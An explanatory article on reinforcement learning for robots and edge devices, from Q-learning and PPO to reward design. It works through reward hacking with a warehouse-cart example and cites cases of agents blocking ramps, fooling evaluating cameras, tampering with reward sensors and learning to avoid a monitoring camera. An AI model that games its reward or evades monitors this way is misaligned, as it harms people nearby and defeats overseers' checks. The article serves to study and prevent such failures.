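# Reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments, and the safety of using it on edge devices

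## How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns how to act by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, that scores the results. In supervised learning, a person supplies the correct answer for each training example, but a reinforcement learner has to find the correct action by trial. An action often affects both the next reward and the starting point for all later actions. Engineers have applied the method to board games, video games, energy storage and robots.

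Unlike an agent that plays a video game, one that controls a robot, vehicle or industrial machine often has to run on a small computer inside the machine, and a bad action can break something or injure someone. Engineers therefore do much of the training in simulation, where a crash does no physical damage, and must then check whether the learned behaviour works in a real building or on a road.

### The decision problem

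The agent is the part of the system that chooses actions. The environment is everything the agent acts on and receives observations and rewards from. In a robot, the environment usually includes the robot's own motors, wheels and sensors, because the agent cannot change them at will. Wear on a wheel is therefore a change in the environment.

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a cart carries boxes through a warehouse to a loading dock. At each step it can drive fast or slowly. Its observation consists of its current sensor readings, such as position, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. Its reward is a number that the designers compute from events, such as 1 for each stretch of aisle it completes and more for each box it delivers. Its policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. A policy can be partly random, so the rule for a given spot could be "drive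 slowly with probability 0.7".

The standard mathematical form of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which consists of:

- a set of states, for instance "in a clear aisle" or "at a junction";
- a set of actions, here fast and slow;
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action (driving fast in a clear aisle might bring the cart to the junction with probability 0.9 and leave it in the aisle with slipping wheels with probability 0.1);
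- rewards for each action in each state.

"Markov" means that the state must contain everything about the past that matters for what happens next. Data from real sensors seldom meets this requirement. For example, a single camera frame shows a person in the aisle but not which way the person is walking. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, describes two common solutions. One treats the last few observations together as the state, which misses anything that happened earlier. The other gives the policy a memory by using a recurrent neural network.

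The agent's aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now contributes 8.1. Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours quicker routes to the same reward. It also sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Reinforcement Learning* explains that a discount of γ amounts to assuming that the interaction ends at each step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.95 and steps of a tenth of a second, the horizon is therefore about two seconds. That is very short for a cart, because if a choice saves half a second now but blocks the dock a minute later, the blocked dock has almost no effect on the agent's decision.

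The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there under a given policy. The value of an action in a state, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking that action and following the policy from then on. The agent receives rewards from the environment but has to learn to predict values. If it knew the true action values for the best policy, it could act perfectly by picking the action with the highest value at each step.

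### One update, step by step

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, estimates those best-policy values directly. In its simplest version it keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action, and after every step it adjusts one entry:

new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the state the agent ends up in, "max" takes the highest value among the actions available there, and η (eta) is the step size.

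Suppose the cart drives fast in a clear aisle, and the table currently gives that choice a value of 4. The cart reaches the junction and receives a reward of 1. At the junction, the better of its two actions has a value of 6. With a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1:

1. The target is the reward plus the discounted best next value: 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4.
2. The error is the target minus the current value: 6.4 − 4 = 2.4.
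3. The new value is 4 + 0.1 × 2.4 = 4.24.

By this evidence, the old value was too low, and the update corrects a tenth of the error. The step is small because the next run may go differently, and small steps average out accidents such as a slipping wheel. If the same thing happened again, the value would rise to 4.456. After ten such updates in total, it would be about 5.56, still well below 6.4.

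The 6 is itself an entry in the table, so any error in it carries into the 4.24. Because each estimate depends on the next, the method can also handle late rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* works through an example with three states in a row, a discount of 0.9, a step size of 1 and a reward of 1 that arrives only on leaving the last state. All values start at zero. In the first episode, only the value of the final action changes, rising to 1. In the second, the value of the action before it becomes 0.9, because that action leads to a state that now has a value of 1. In the third, the value of the first action becomes 0.81. The first action gains value without being rewarded directly because information about the reward moves back one state per episode.

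A step size of 1 works there because the little world has no randomness. With a step size of 0.1, three straight runs down the same row would leave the first action with a value of only 0.00081. This slow learning is a large part of why reinforcement learning needs so much experience. When a bad choice has consequences only hundreds of steps later, its value may take many repetitions to reflect them.

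### Trying actions out

An agent that always took the action with the highest current value might never discover a better one. If the cart's first slow runs went badly, it could keep driving fast from then on. So the agent has to explore by sometimes taking actions that look worse. Under the simplest rule, it picks a random action with some small probability and the best-looking one otherwise. The table version of Q-learning has been proven to converge to the correct values, but *Reinforcement Learning* notes that the proof holds only if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the step size shrinks in a suitable way.

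Random exploration ignores how bad an action looks, while Boltzmann exploration gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability. *Reinforcement Learning* compares the two for a choice between two actions, with a random pick one time in ten. The random rule takes the worse-looking action with probability 0.05, whether the estimates are 4.9 and 5.1 or 2 and 8. The Boltzmann rule takes it with probability 0.45 in the first case and almost never in the second. At a probability of 0.05, a cart that decides ten times a second takes the worse-looking action about once every two seconds. The Boltzmann rule is gentler on the machine only where the estimates are already good, and the agent has to try actions to improve its estimates.

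### Policy gradients and actor-critic methods

A table works for a handful of states. A cart with a laser scanner has far too many to list, so current methods usually replace the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for states that do not exactly match any it was trained on. With a network, the estimates are no longer guaranteed to converge. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a combination known as the deadly triad: an approximate value function, updates towards the method's own estimates (the 6 above), and experience that came from a different policy. Together they can make the estimates grow without bound, even in a simple problem. A common remedy is to compute the targets with a frozen older copy of the network, so that they do not shift at every update.

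Picking the highest-valued action is also awkward when the action is a steering angle or a set of joint positions instead of a choice between fast and slow. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, distinguishes value-based methods, where the policy is implicit in the values, from policy-optimisation methods, which represent the policy explicitly and improve it directly. Most policy-optimisation methods use policy gradients. In the oldest version, REINFORCE, the agent completes an episode, computes the return that followed each action, and shifts the policy's parameters so that actions with high returns become more probable. These updates are noisy because one lucky episode raises the probability of everything the agent did in it, including its mistakes.

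Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by training a second network, the critic, to predict returns. The policy, called the actor, is updated using the advantage, which is the actual return minus the critic's prediction. If the cart drives slowly through a junction and collects a return of 7 where the critic predicted 5, the advantage is 2, and the update makes driving slowly there more probable. A return of 4 would give an advantage of −1 and make it less probable.

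The most common actor-critic method in robotics is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. *RSL-RL* (2025), which presents a software library for robot learning, attributes its popularity to robustness and simplicity. PPO compares the probability of an action under the new policy with its probability under the old one. *Contrastive Representation Learning for Robust Sim-to-Real Transfer of Adaptive Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) writes the objective out as

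L = average of min( ratio × A, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where A is the advantage and ε is a small number such as 0.2. Say the cart used to drive slowly at the junction with probability 0.5, and this went well. Raising the probability to 0.6 gives a ratio of 1.2 and improves the objective. Raising it further brings no additional gain from that piece of experience. For an action that went badly, the gain stops once the ratio has fallen to 0.8.

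The humanoid paper describes the resulting updates as conservative. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) more carefully, and correctly, describes the clip as a simple substitute for a hard limit on policy change, not a safety guarantee. The clip acts on probabilities and contains no information about how the actions affect the people in the aisle.

The critic is used only during training, so it doesn't have to run on the robot, which matters for small machines. Designers can also give it information that the robot will never have. The humanoid's critic, for example, received a global map, while its actor worked from an 84-number sensor reading.

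### Fresh experience or stored experience

PPO is an on-policy method, which means it learns from experience that its current policy has just produced and then needs a new batch. Off-policy methods such as Q-learning can learn from steps taken by an older version of the policy or by a different controller. They usually store past steps in a replay buffer, where each entry records a state, an action, the reward and the next state. The agent draws entries at random and can reuse each one many times. The random draws also break up long runs of nearly identical steps, which would otherwise destabilize the network's training. A cart with a replay buffer could learn from one near miss at the junction several hundred times.

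The saving could be large, because on-policy learning uses a lot of experience. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) reports training a walking policy with PPO on 1.966 billion samples from 4,096 parallel simulated environments. The policy makes 50 decisions a second, so at one sample per decision, a single real robot would have to walk nonstop for roughly fifteen months to collect as many.

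*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* recommends PPO where new experience is easy to collect, as in parallel simulation, and points to replay-based methods where experience is hard to collect from the robot. The usual replay-based methods are soft actor-critic (SAC) and TD3, both actor-critic methods. Old replay entries can mislead the agent once they no longer match the current policy or the current building.

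It is less clear which approach gives better policies when both can train in simulation, and the published comparisons conflict. *LocoMuJoCo* (2026) trained PPO, SAC and TD3 to imitate 13 recorded motions on a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid, with five runs per motion. PPO reached an average return of about 1,530, SAC about 1,260 and TD3 about 1,080. All three lasted about 900 to 925 of the 1,000 steps, so the differences in return probably reflect how closely they matched the motions more than how often they fell. The three methods also shared one file of training settings, which may have suited PPO better.

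In simulated sprinting, the order was reversed. In *Learning Realistic Athletic Sprinting Without Demonstrations* (2026), the TD3 and SAC policies covered about 100 metres in 10 seconds, and the PPO policies about 60. Training took around 12 hours with TD3 and SAC, which use replay, and up to 36 to 48 hours with PPO. Running the simulator took most of that time, which favours any method that needs fewer steps. *FlashSAC* (2026) also reports that a replay-based method outperformed PPO on robot hands and humanoids, though only slightly on simpler tasks. The method's own developers ran that test, and in the same experiments FastTD3, another replay-based method, frequently failed or did poorly.

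Robot training seems to be shifting slightly away from PPO. *UniLab* (2026) still calls it the practical default for much large-scale robot training, but *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) uses fast versions of SAC and TD3 instead. People probably use PPO more because it is easy to use and simulation takes little compute than because it is generally better. For a machine that must learn from its own limited experience, a method that replays past experience looks like the better starting point.

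### Learning with or without a model

The methods so far are model-free, meaning that they learn values or a policy without learning to predict what the environment will do. Model-based methods learn a predictive model from data, or start with a known one, and use it to work out a policy. If the cart has driven fast through the clear aisle 100 times and reached the junction 90 times, its model gives that transition a probability of 0.9. The cart can then calculate the probable result of another fast run without making one.

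This can greatly reduce the amount of real interaction needed, which is its main attraction when every step wears out a machine, but errors in the model lead to errors in the policy. *Reinforcement Learning* describes how the two stages often alternate. The agent acts with a half-finished policy, improves the model with the new data, and then improves the policy again. Although a simulator is also a model of the environment, running PPO inside one still counts as model-free, because the algorithm only collects samples from the simulator and never calculates with the transition probabilities.

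### What an edge device does with a policy

An edge device is a computer that runs the policy where people use it, with limited memory, power and connectivity. Examples include the computer on the warehouse cart and the processors in a drone, a phone or a factory controller. The alternative is to send observations to a data centre and wait for an action to come back. At 50 decisions a second, every round trip would have to fit into 20 milliseconds.

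Running a finished policy need not take much of a computer. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), a review, puts learned walking policies below 10 million parameters. The one that needed 1.966 billion samples has three hidden layers of 128 units, which by a rough count makes about 40,000 parameters. The heavy part is the learning, so it matters a great deal how much of it the device itself has to do. It can use reinforcement learning in three ways:

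- **Running a fixed policy.** Training is over before deployment and the parameters no longer change. Walking controllers for legged robots, trained entirely in simulation, are the widespread example in the legged-robot review.
- **Adjusting a small part.** Most of the policy stays as it was, and the device tunes a few quantities as it works. The same review describes robots that continuously estimate physical parameters of their own system and adapt their walking accordingly. This is something of a borderline case, since the estimate can change while the policy network does not.
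- **Continuing to learn in full.** The device, or a computer working with it, keeps updating the whole policy from new experience. Such an agent is a continual learner. The cart would be one if it went on applying the Q-learning update on every trip. This is the least settled of the three uses: the review lists learning from limited data and adaptation to the real world among the challenges that persist.

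A fixed policy is much easier to test, because the policy that runs is the one the engineers tested, but it cannot correct itself. An agent that keeps learning can correct its mistakes, though it may also learn something worse after testing ends.

### Three assumptions

The textbook method assumes that the reward measures what the designers want. The step from 4 to 4.24 would be the same even if the reward of 1 had been given for the wrong thing. If the cart earns reward for completing stretches of aisle and loses none for crushing boxes, better learning can lead to more crushed boxes. Researchers call this failure reward hacking.

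The convergence proof for Q-learning also assumes that transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed. A real warehouse gets new shelving, a polished floor and a different shift of workers. Such non-stationarity (change over time in how the environment responds or in what earns reward) makes previously correct value estimates wrong. The shrinking step size that the proof requires makes the agent correct these errors more and more slowly.

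Finally, the method assumes that the agent may try any action. The proof that it works requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state indefinitely, including driving fast towards a person. The cart can do this as often as needed in a simulator, but in the warehouse its designers have to prevent it, for instance with hard limits on speed or a separate cost signal that counts unsafe events. With these restrictions, the proof's condition is no longer fully met.

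## Writing a reward and finding its faults

The designers of the warehouse cart want quick deliveries without harm to people or boxes. No sensor measures this true objective, so they train the cart on a proxy reward, a measurable signal that stands in for it. The proxy reward might be the number of boxes scanned at the dock, minus a penalty for each bump that a contact sensor detects. Any difference between the proxy reward and the true objective is reward misspecification. Reward hacking happens when the agent increases the proxy reward in a way that makes it do worse on the true objective.

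### Task terms, penalties and weights

Most handwritten rewards are weighted sums. One for the cart might be

reward = 1 × boxes delivered − 5 × contacts reported + a bonus for progress

Each part of the reward can go wrong. The task term counts scanner readings, so a cart that carries one box past the scanner twice is credited with two deliveries. The penalty covers only what the designers thought of and can detect, and this formula doesn't penalize parking in front of a fire exit. With weights of 5 to 1, bumping into someone cancels out five deliveries, so a cart would do it to gain six. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car, whose reward has to cover arrival time, comfort and traffic law, which are hard to measure and hard to weigh against each other.

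Reward terms that look sensible alone can also combine badly. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.1 per step to discourage delay, and any contact ends the run. When the cart is 80 steps from the dock, finishing the trip brings 8 in penalties and a reward of 1, for a total of −7 without discounting. Hitting the nearest shelf brings a penalty of only 5, so the cart scores higher by crashing.

### Shaping

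Learning is slow when the reward arrives only at the dock, so designers often add shaping, which is extra reward for intermediate progress. The bonus for each completed stretch of aisle is an example, and it is easy to get wrong.

Suppose the cart starts three stretches from the dock, the discount is 0.9 and the run ends on delivery. In this version, each stretch driven earns 1, in either direction, and delivering the box earns 5. Driving straight to the dock returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × (1 + 5) = 6.76. Driving back and forth over the same stretch forever returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the best policy under this reward never delivers the box.

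Ng, Harada and Russell found the condition that rules this out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the bonus for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ (phi), the potential, is any bounded function of the state, with a value of zero wherever a run ends. For the cart, Φ could be minus the number of stretches left to the dock. A step forward from three stretches away then earns 0.9 × (−2) + 3 = 1.2, and the step back earns 0.9 × (−3) + 2 = −0.7. The next two steps forward would earn 1.1 and 1.

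Driving straight to the dock collects 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.81 × 1 = 3 in shaping, and driving back and forth forever collects the same total. In the discounted sum, every intermediate potential cancels, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which is 3 whatever the cart does. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy depends only on the reward for the box. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any shaping bonus without this form changes the best policy for some combination of environment and reward.

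The guarantee covers only the policy that is best under the proxy reward, so any fault in the proxy remains. It doesn't cover a half-trained policy, which may behave quite differently with shaping than without.

### The cart with a faulty contact sensor

Suppose now that the reward has no shaping, deliveries earn 1, each reported contact costs 5, and the sensor reports only one contact in four. The invented figures per hour are:

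| | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Deliveries | 12 | 9 |
| Actual contacts | 2 | 0 |
| Reported contacts, on average | 0.5 | 0 |
| Proxy reward | 12 − 5 × 0.5 = 9.5 | 9 |
| True objective | 12 − 5 × 2 = 2 | 9 |

The proxy reward scores fast driving slightly higher, but the true objective scores it far lower. The learning algorithm is not at fault, and a better one would settle on fast driving sooner.

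Slow driving would correctly rank higher if the sensor reported more than three contacts in ten. Designers who know the reporting rate could also correct the ranking by raising the penalty above 6. A penalty of 20 would make the average penalty per contact correct as well, at 5, because the sensor reports a quarter of contacts.

That correction is fragile, though. If a medium speed gave 11 deliveries an hour and one contact every five hours, its true value would be 11 − 5 × 0.2 = 10, the best of the three speeds. But if someone repaired the sensor and left the penalty at 20, medium speed would score 7 and the cart would drive slowly. The problem is worse if the missed contacts aren't random. If the sensor covers only the front of the cart, a policy that lets the cart's sides brush against people receives no penalty for those contacts, however large the penalty is, and training will tend to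 produce that policy.

### When a proxy can be hacked at all

The cart fits the definition that Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave for a hackable pair of rewards. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if some pair of policies exists that they rank in opposite orders. With J for the expected return, this means

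J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic and bedroom, no choice of rooms produces a strict reversal. If it rewards only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although those two are worth twice as much. Small errors in the weights can also be harmless. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen have true values of 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable. If the kitchen's true value rises to 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone, although the kitchen is worth more.

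These cases are safe only if the robot's policy is deterministic. If policies can be random, the proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom also fails. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, gets an average of 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order.

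Skalse and colleagues proved that this is general. Across all random policies in a finite environment, two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. A policy's return is the sum of the rewards for each pair of state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits that pair. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift those visits in many directions. Unless one of those exceptions holds, some shift raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. For a finite list of policies, a non-trivial unhackable proxy always exists, but knowing this doesn't help much in writing one.

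By this standard almost every practical reward is hackable, so the standard is of limited use as a test. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts policies with a low proxy score and a high true value, which training is unlikely to reach and which do little harm. A hackable reward also does not always lead to hacking. Still, their advice to train a policy with a learned reward in a controlled setting, and to validate that policy before deployment, seems right.

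### Sudden failures in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied how often reward hacking happens. They wrote faulty proxy rewards by hand for several simulated environments, including road traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose control in people with diabetes. Skalse and colleagues report that agents hacked the reward in five of the nine settings.

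The more important result for engineers is that agents with larger networks, longer training or finer control over their actions often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. Sometimes, past a certain level of capability, the agent abruptly switched to a different kind of behaviour and the true reward fell sharply. The two rewards can also rise together for much of a training run before the true reward collapses. The experiments are now old and the agents were small by current standards, but a reward that worked for a small network still has to be tested again when the network grows.

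### Hacking relative to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues reused these three environments to support a less strict definition of reward hacking. They start from a reference policy, a known way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. A signal counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations that the reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

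In the traffic simulator, a few autonomous cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive like humans, the two rewards rise together. But the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely while cars on the ramps stood still. In the glucose environment, the true reward reflects the patient's health, and the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin.

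The table gives the true rewards that Laidlaw and colleagues measured, as medians over five training runs. Higher, meaning closer to zero, is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Trained on the proxy, with a penalty for unfamiliar situations | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
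| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

The penalty in the third row rests on a theorem. Write r for the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²) ]

where χ² (chi-squared) grows as the new policy spends more time in situations that were rare under the reference policy. For example, take a correlation of 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1. With χ² at 2, the true gain is at least 0.19. With χ² at 4, the bound falls to −0.25 and no longer rules out hacking.

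The penalty has to apply to the situations a policy leads to, not only to its actions. In the glucose environment, penalising changes in the action probabilities left patients slightly worse off than the reference policy did. Giving a little less insulin at each step is a small change in action, but over time it took glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

The results in the third row are probably somewhat better than a designer would get in practice. They use the best penalty strength for each method, and choosing it requires the true reward, which a designer usually doesn't have. Calculating the correlation r also requires the true reward, although a designer could estimate r from a sample of carefully judged episodes.

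Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, published a more cautious method in April 2026. It assumes that the true reward could be any function with the given correlation, works out the one that would be worst for the current policy, and improves the policy against that. The worst case has a formula, so training doesn't need a separate search for it. In the same units as before, the resulting bound is

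true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

With the numbers above, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.19 when χ² is 2, and −0.24 instead of −0.25 when it is 4. The difference is larger when nearly all of the policy's departure from the reference goes into raising the proxy, as when χ² is 1 and the bound is 0.8 instead of 0.5. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in five environments. They also offer a version for rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which lets engineers see which features would hurt the policy most. For the cart, that could show how much depends on the contact term.

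Both bounds assume that the new policy never enters a situation that the reference policy never visits. In the cart example, a slow-driving reference policy has no contacts, so the proxy and the true objective agree perfectly on everything it does. Their correlation is 1, yet switching to fast driving lowers the true objective from 9 to 2. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because fast driving enters situations the theorem doesn't cover, but a designer who looked only at the correlation would have no warning. Whether the fast policy counts as an improvement also depends on the reference, since it would improve on a reckless driver with a true value of 1.

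### Flawed scores and exploited simulators

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of unexpected behaviour, 16 of them documented for the first time, from the work of over 100 researchers. It distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break the intended constraints of their environment. Engineers should keep the two apart because they need different fixes.

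In one of the collected cases, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game, which made it appear to succeed. In others, systems got around human oversight of physical manipulation tasks. Skalse and colleagues describe an older example in which a robot meant to grasp an object placed itself between the object and the camera, which fooled the model that evaluated it. They also describe a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course. In all of these cases, the environment worked as built but the score rewarded the wrong thing.

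Exploiting a flaw in the simulator is different from exploiting a flaw in the reward. In a common benchmark with a simulated running animal, one agent discovered a cartwheeling movement that beat earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. Rewarding speed was reasonable, but the simulated physics was no longer a fair test.

Something similar happened in hardware when an automated search for an oscillator circuit produced one that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. The designers had assumed that the circuit would generate its own signal, but nothing in the set-up required it to. The search used simulated evolution, not reinforcement learning, but the same mistake can be made when writing a reward.

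These faults affect the proxy reward differently once the policy runs in the target environment. If the simulated cart has learned to gain speed by wedging a wheel into a badly simulated shelf, its proxy reward will drop in the real warehouse and the engineers will notice. A cart that exploits the faulty contact sensor will still score 9.5 there. A more accurate simulator would remove the wheel trick, but simulating the sensor more accurately would only teach the cart more reliably to hit people the sensor misses.

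### Rewards from vision-language models

For many household and factory tasks, it is hard to write a formula that measures success. An increasingly common alternative is to use a vision-language model, a neural network that takes both images and text as input, to score images of the robot at work.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained two such models to score a whole episode from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect completion). Large collections of robot video contain mostly successes, so the researchers had to create negative examples. They kept some videos but changed the instruction, so a robot that correctly put a pepper into a pot appeared to fail at cleaning the pot. They also cut successful videos short. This gave about 45,000 training examples. Without the negative examples, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450 points.

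The larger model had the lowest error of 22 models on a test set of 2,831 episodes that people had checked. It was off by 0.665 points on average, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Its error varied widely between robots, and averaged 1.394 on one two-armed robot.

Lower error did seem to produce better policies. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the success of policies trained with it in simulation. They then trained a real robot arm on two tasks and tested each policy 20 times:

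| Source of reward | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human judge | 75% | 90% |

That is a useful result for a reward that needs no human judge, even with so few trials. But the average error on a fixed set of videos can miss the errors that matter most, because training changes which videos the model sees. Suppose success scores 5 and failure scores 1, so a legitimate technique that succeeds half the time averages 3. Suppose also that a certain camera-blocking movement always fails but scores 4. If such movements make up 2% of the test videos, they add only 0.06 to the average error. A learner that tries the movement once or twice will still begin to favour it, because its score is higher than 3, and soon most of the learner's episodes may contain it.

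Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, went further and scored single moments during an episode. They took video from 24 sources and labelled each frame by its position in time, so a frame 30% of the way through a successful episode counts as 30% progress. This requires no human labelling, but time is itself a proxy for progress. If a robot drops the object and picks it up again, the labels still show steady progress.

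Their progress model had an average error of 0.302 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.378 before training. If the test frames were spread evenly over the eleven possible labels, as the training frames were, a model that always answered 0.5 would have a lower error of 0.273. Such a model would be useless as a reward, while the trained one could usually tell more advanced states from less advanced ones. Average error therefore seems a poor measure of a reward model, and how well it ranks states matters more. A separate model that judged whether the task was complete was right 69.38% of the time, practically the same as before training.

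The gains in simulation were small. A policy that started at 55.62% success reached 58.94% with the progress reward and 60.69% with the simulator's own reward. With RoboReward 8B as the scorer, it fell to 53.37%. RoboReward's developers built it to judge complete episodes, but here it scored the robot every ten steps, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Wu and colleagues also trained only one policy per condition, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

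Their tests on real robots show more about the effects of bad scores. They recorded 60 attempts at each of four tasks, scored them, and trained the policy to imitate the attempts that scored well. The policy's success rate rose on all four tasks when the scores came from the specialised model. With scores from the unspecialised model, it rose on two tasks and fell on the others, from 46.7% to 18.3% for opening a drawer and from 43.3% to 31.7% for stacking a can on a cube. On pulling out a tissue, however, the unspecialised model's scores led to a higher success rate than the specialised model's, 95.0% against 88.3%. A designer could hardly have predicted these results from the models' general ability.

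Scoring is also slow for a small device. One progress score took about 0.36 seconds on a workstation graphics card, and a robot that makes 50 decisions a second would make 18 in that time. For now, such models seem better suited to training or judging recorded episodes than to scoring every step on the device.

### Missing, late and corrupted rewards on the device

In a simulator, the reward always arrives immediately and exactly as written, but an agent that keeps learning on a real cart depends on sensors, cables and a wireless link to the dock for its reward.

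When a reading goes missing, software often records a zero, which can be badly wrong. In the earlier Q-learning example, the current value of driving fast was 4 and the discounted value of the next state was 5.4. If the cart hits someone and receives −5, the target is 0.4 and the value falls to 3.64. If the message reporting the collision is lost and the software writes 0, the target is 5.4 and the value rises to 4.14, so the cart learns to favour driving fast. Losing a delivery reward has the opposite effect and makes good behaviour look useless.

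Delay causes a different error. If a contact report takes three seconds to arrive and the cart makes ten decisions a second, the penalty is assigned to an action 30 steps too late, perhaps to the braking that followed the collision. Designers can mostly avoid this by timestamping each event and holding back recent experience until its rewards have arrived, which is fairly easy with a replay buffer.

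Corruption is harder because a false reading looks like a real one. Everitt and colleagues introduced the corrupt reward Markov decision process in 2017 to describe it. Skalse and colleagues explain that this model distinguishes the reward the agent sees from the uncorrupted one, as other work distinguishes the proxy from the true reward. The model also covers reward tampering, where the agent interferes with the sensor or the stored signal. Laidlaw and colleagues tested a toy version in which a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant appear watered. The policy trained on the corrupted signal earned a true reward of 2.35, compared with 5.86 for the reference policy.

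*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes scaling down the reward when it is uncertain, as measured by disagreement among several value estimates or among human annotators. Singha claims up to 93.6% fewer reward-hacking incidents, but this is one researcher's own test and the annotators were simulated. The method also assumes that bad rewards come with high uncertainty. If a contact sensor never registers the cart's side brushing against someone, this produces no disagreement, so the method would not reduce the reward.

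Parisi and colleagues, in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2024), treat missing rewards as part of the decision problem. In their model, the agent sees the environment's reward only through a monitor, which can also return "unknown". The monitor has its own states, and the agent may be able to act on it, sometimes incurring a penalty. The agent tries to maximise the actual rewards, seen or unseen, minus any monitoring penalties.

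For the cart, the monitor could be a ceiling camera that detects every contact in one aisle. If software counts undetected contacts as zero, fast driving appears to earn 2 an hour under the camera and 12 elsewhere, so the cart learns to avoid the camera. In the monitored version, the cart's goal is to maximize the true reward, which for fast driving is 2 an hour in both places. The cart can estimate the penalty for a contact from those under the camera and apply it in the other aisles.

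The proof that an agent can learn the best policy in this setting assumes that the monitor is truthful, meaning it returns either the correct reward or "unknown", and that the agent can observe every relevant reward at least some of the time. The cart's faulty sensor breaks the first assumption because it reports "no contact" when it should report "unknown". For this approach to help, the device therefore needs a way to detect a failed sensor, such as a self-test or a comparison with a second sensor.

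### Finding the faults

Designers can first test a reward without any training by writing down some extreme policies and working out by hand what each would earn. For the cart, these could include standing still, driving at full speed, going back and forth over one stretch, crashing at once and carrying the same box past the scanner repeatedly. If the proxy ranks any of them above an ordinary careful trip, the reward needs to be changed. This test would have revealed the problems with the aisle bonus of 1 and the time charge that made crashing attractive. It would have revealed the problem with the contact sensor only if someone had asked how often the sensor misses a contact.

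For that, the designers need a measure of the real task that doesn't depend on the reward's sensors. In the warehouse, it could be damaged boxes, reports from workers or people counting contacts on video. At two contacts an hour, five hours of fast driving should show about ten on video and two or three in the sensor log. Five hours of slow driving would show none in either, so the check has to cover the behaviour that training is moving towards. The separate measure should also stay out of the reward, because once the agent trains on it, it becomes part of the proxy and is no longer an independent check. Hard limits on contacts need the same care, because a limit that relies on the faulty sensor would miss the same contacts.

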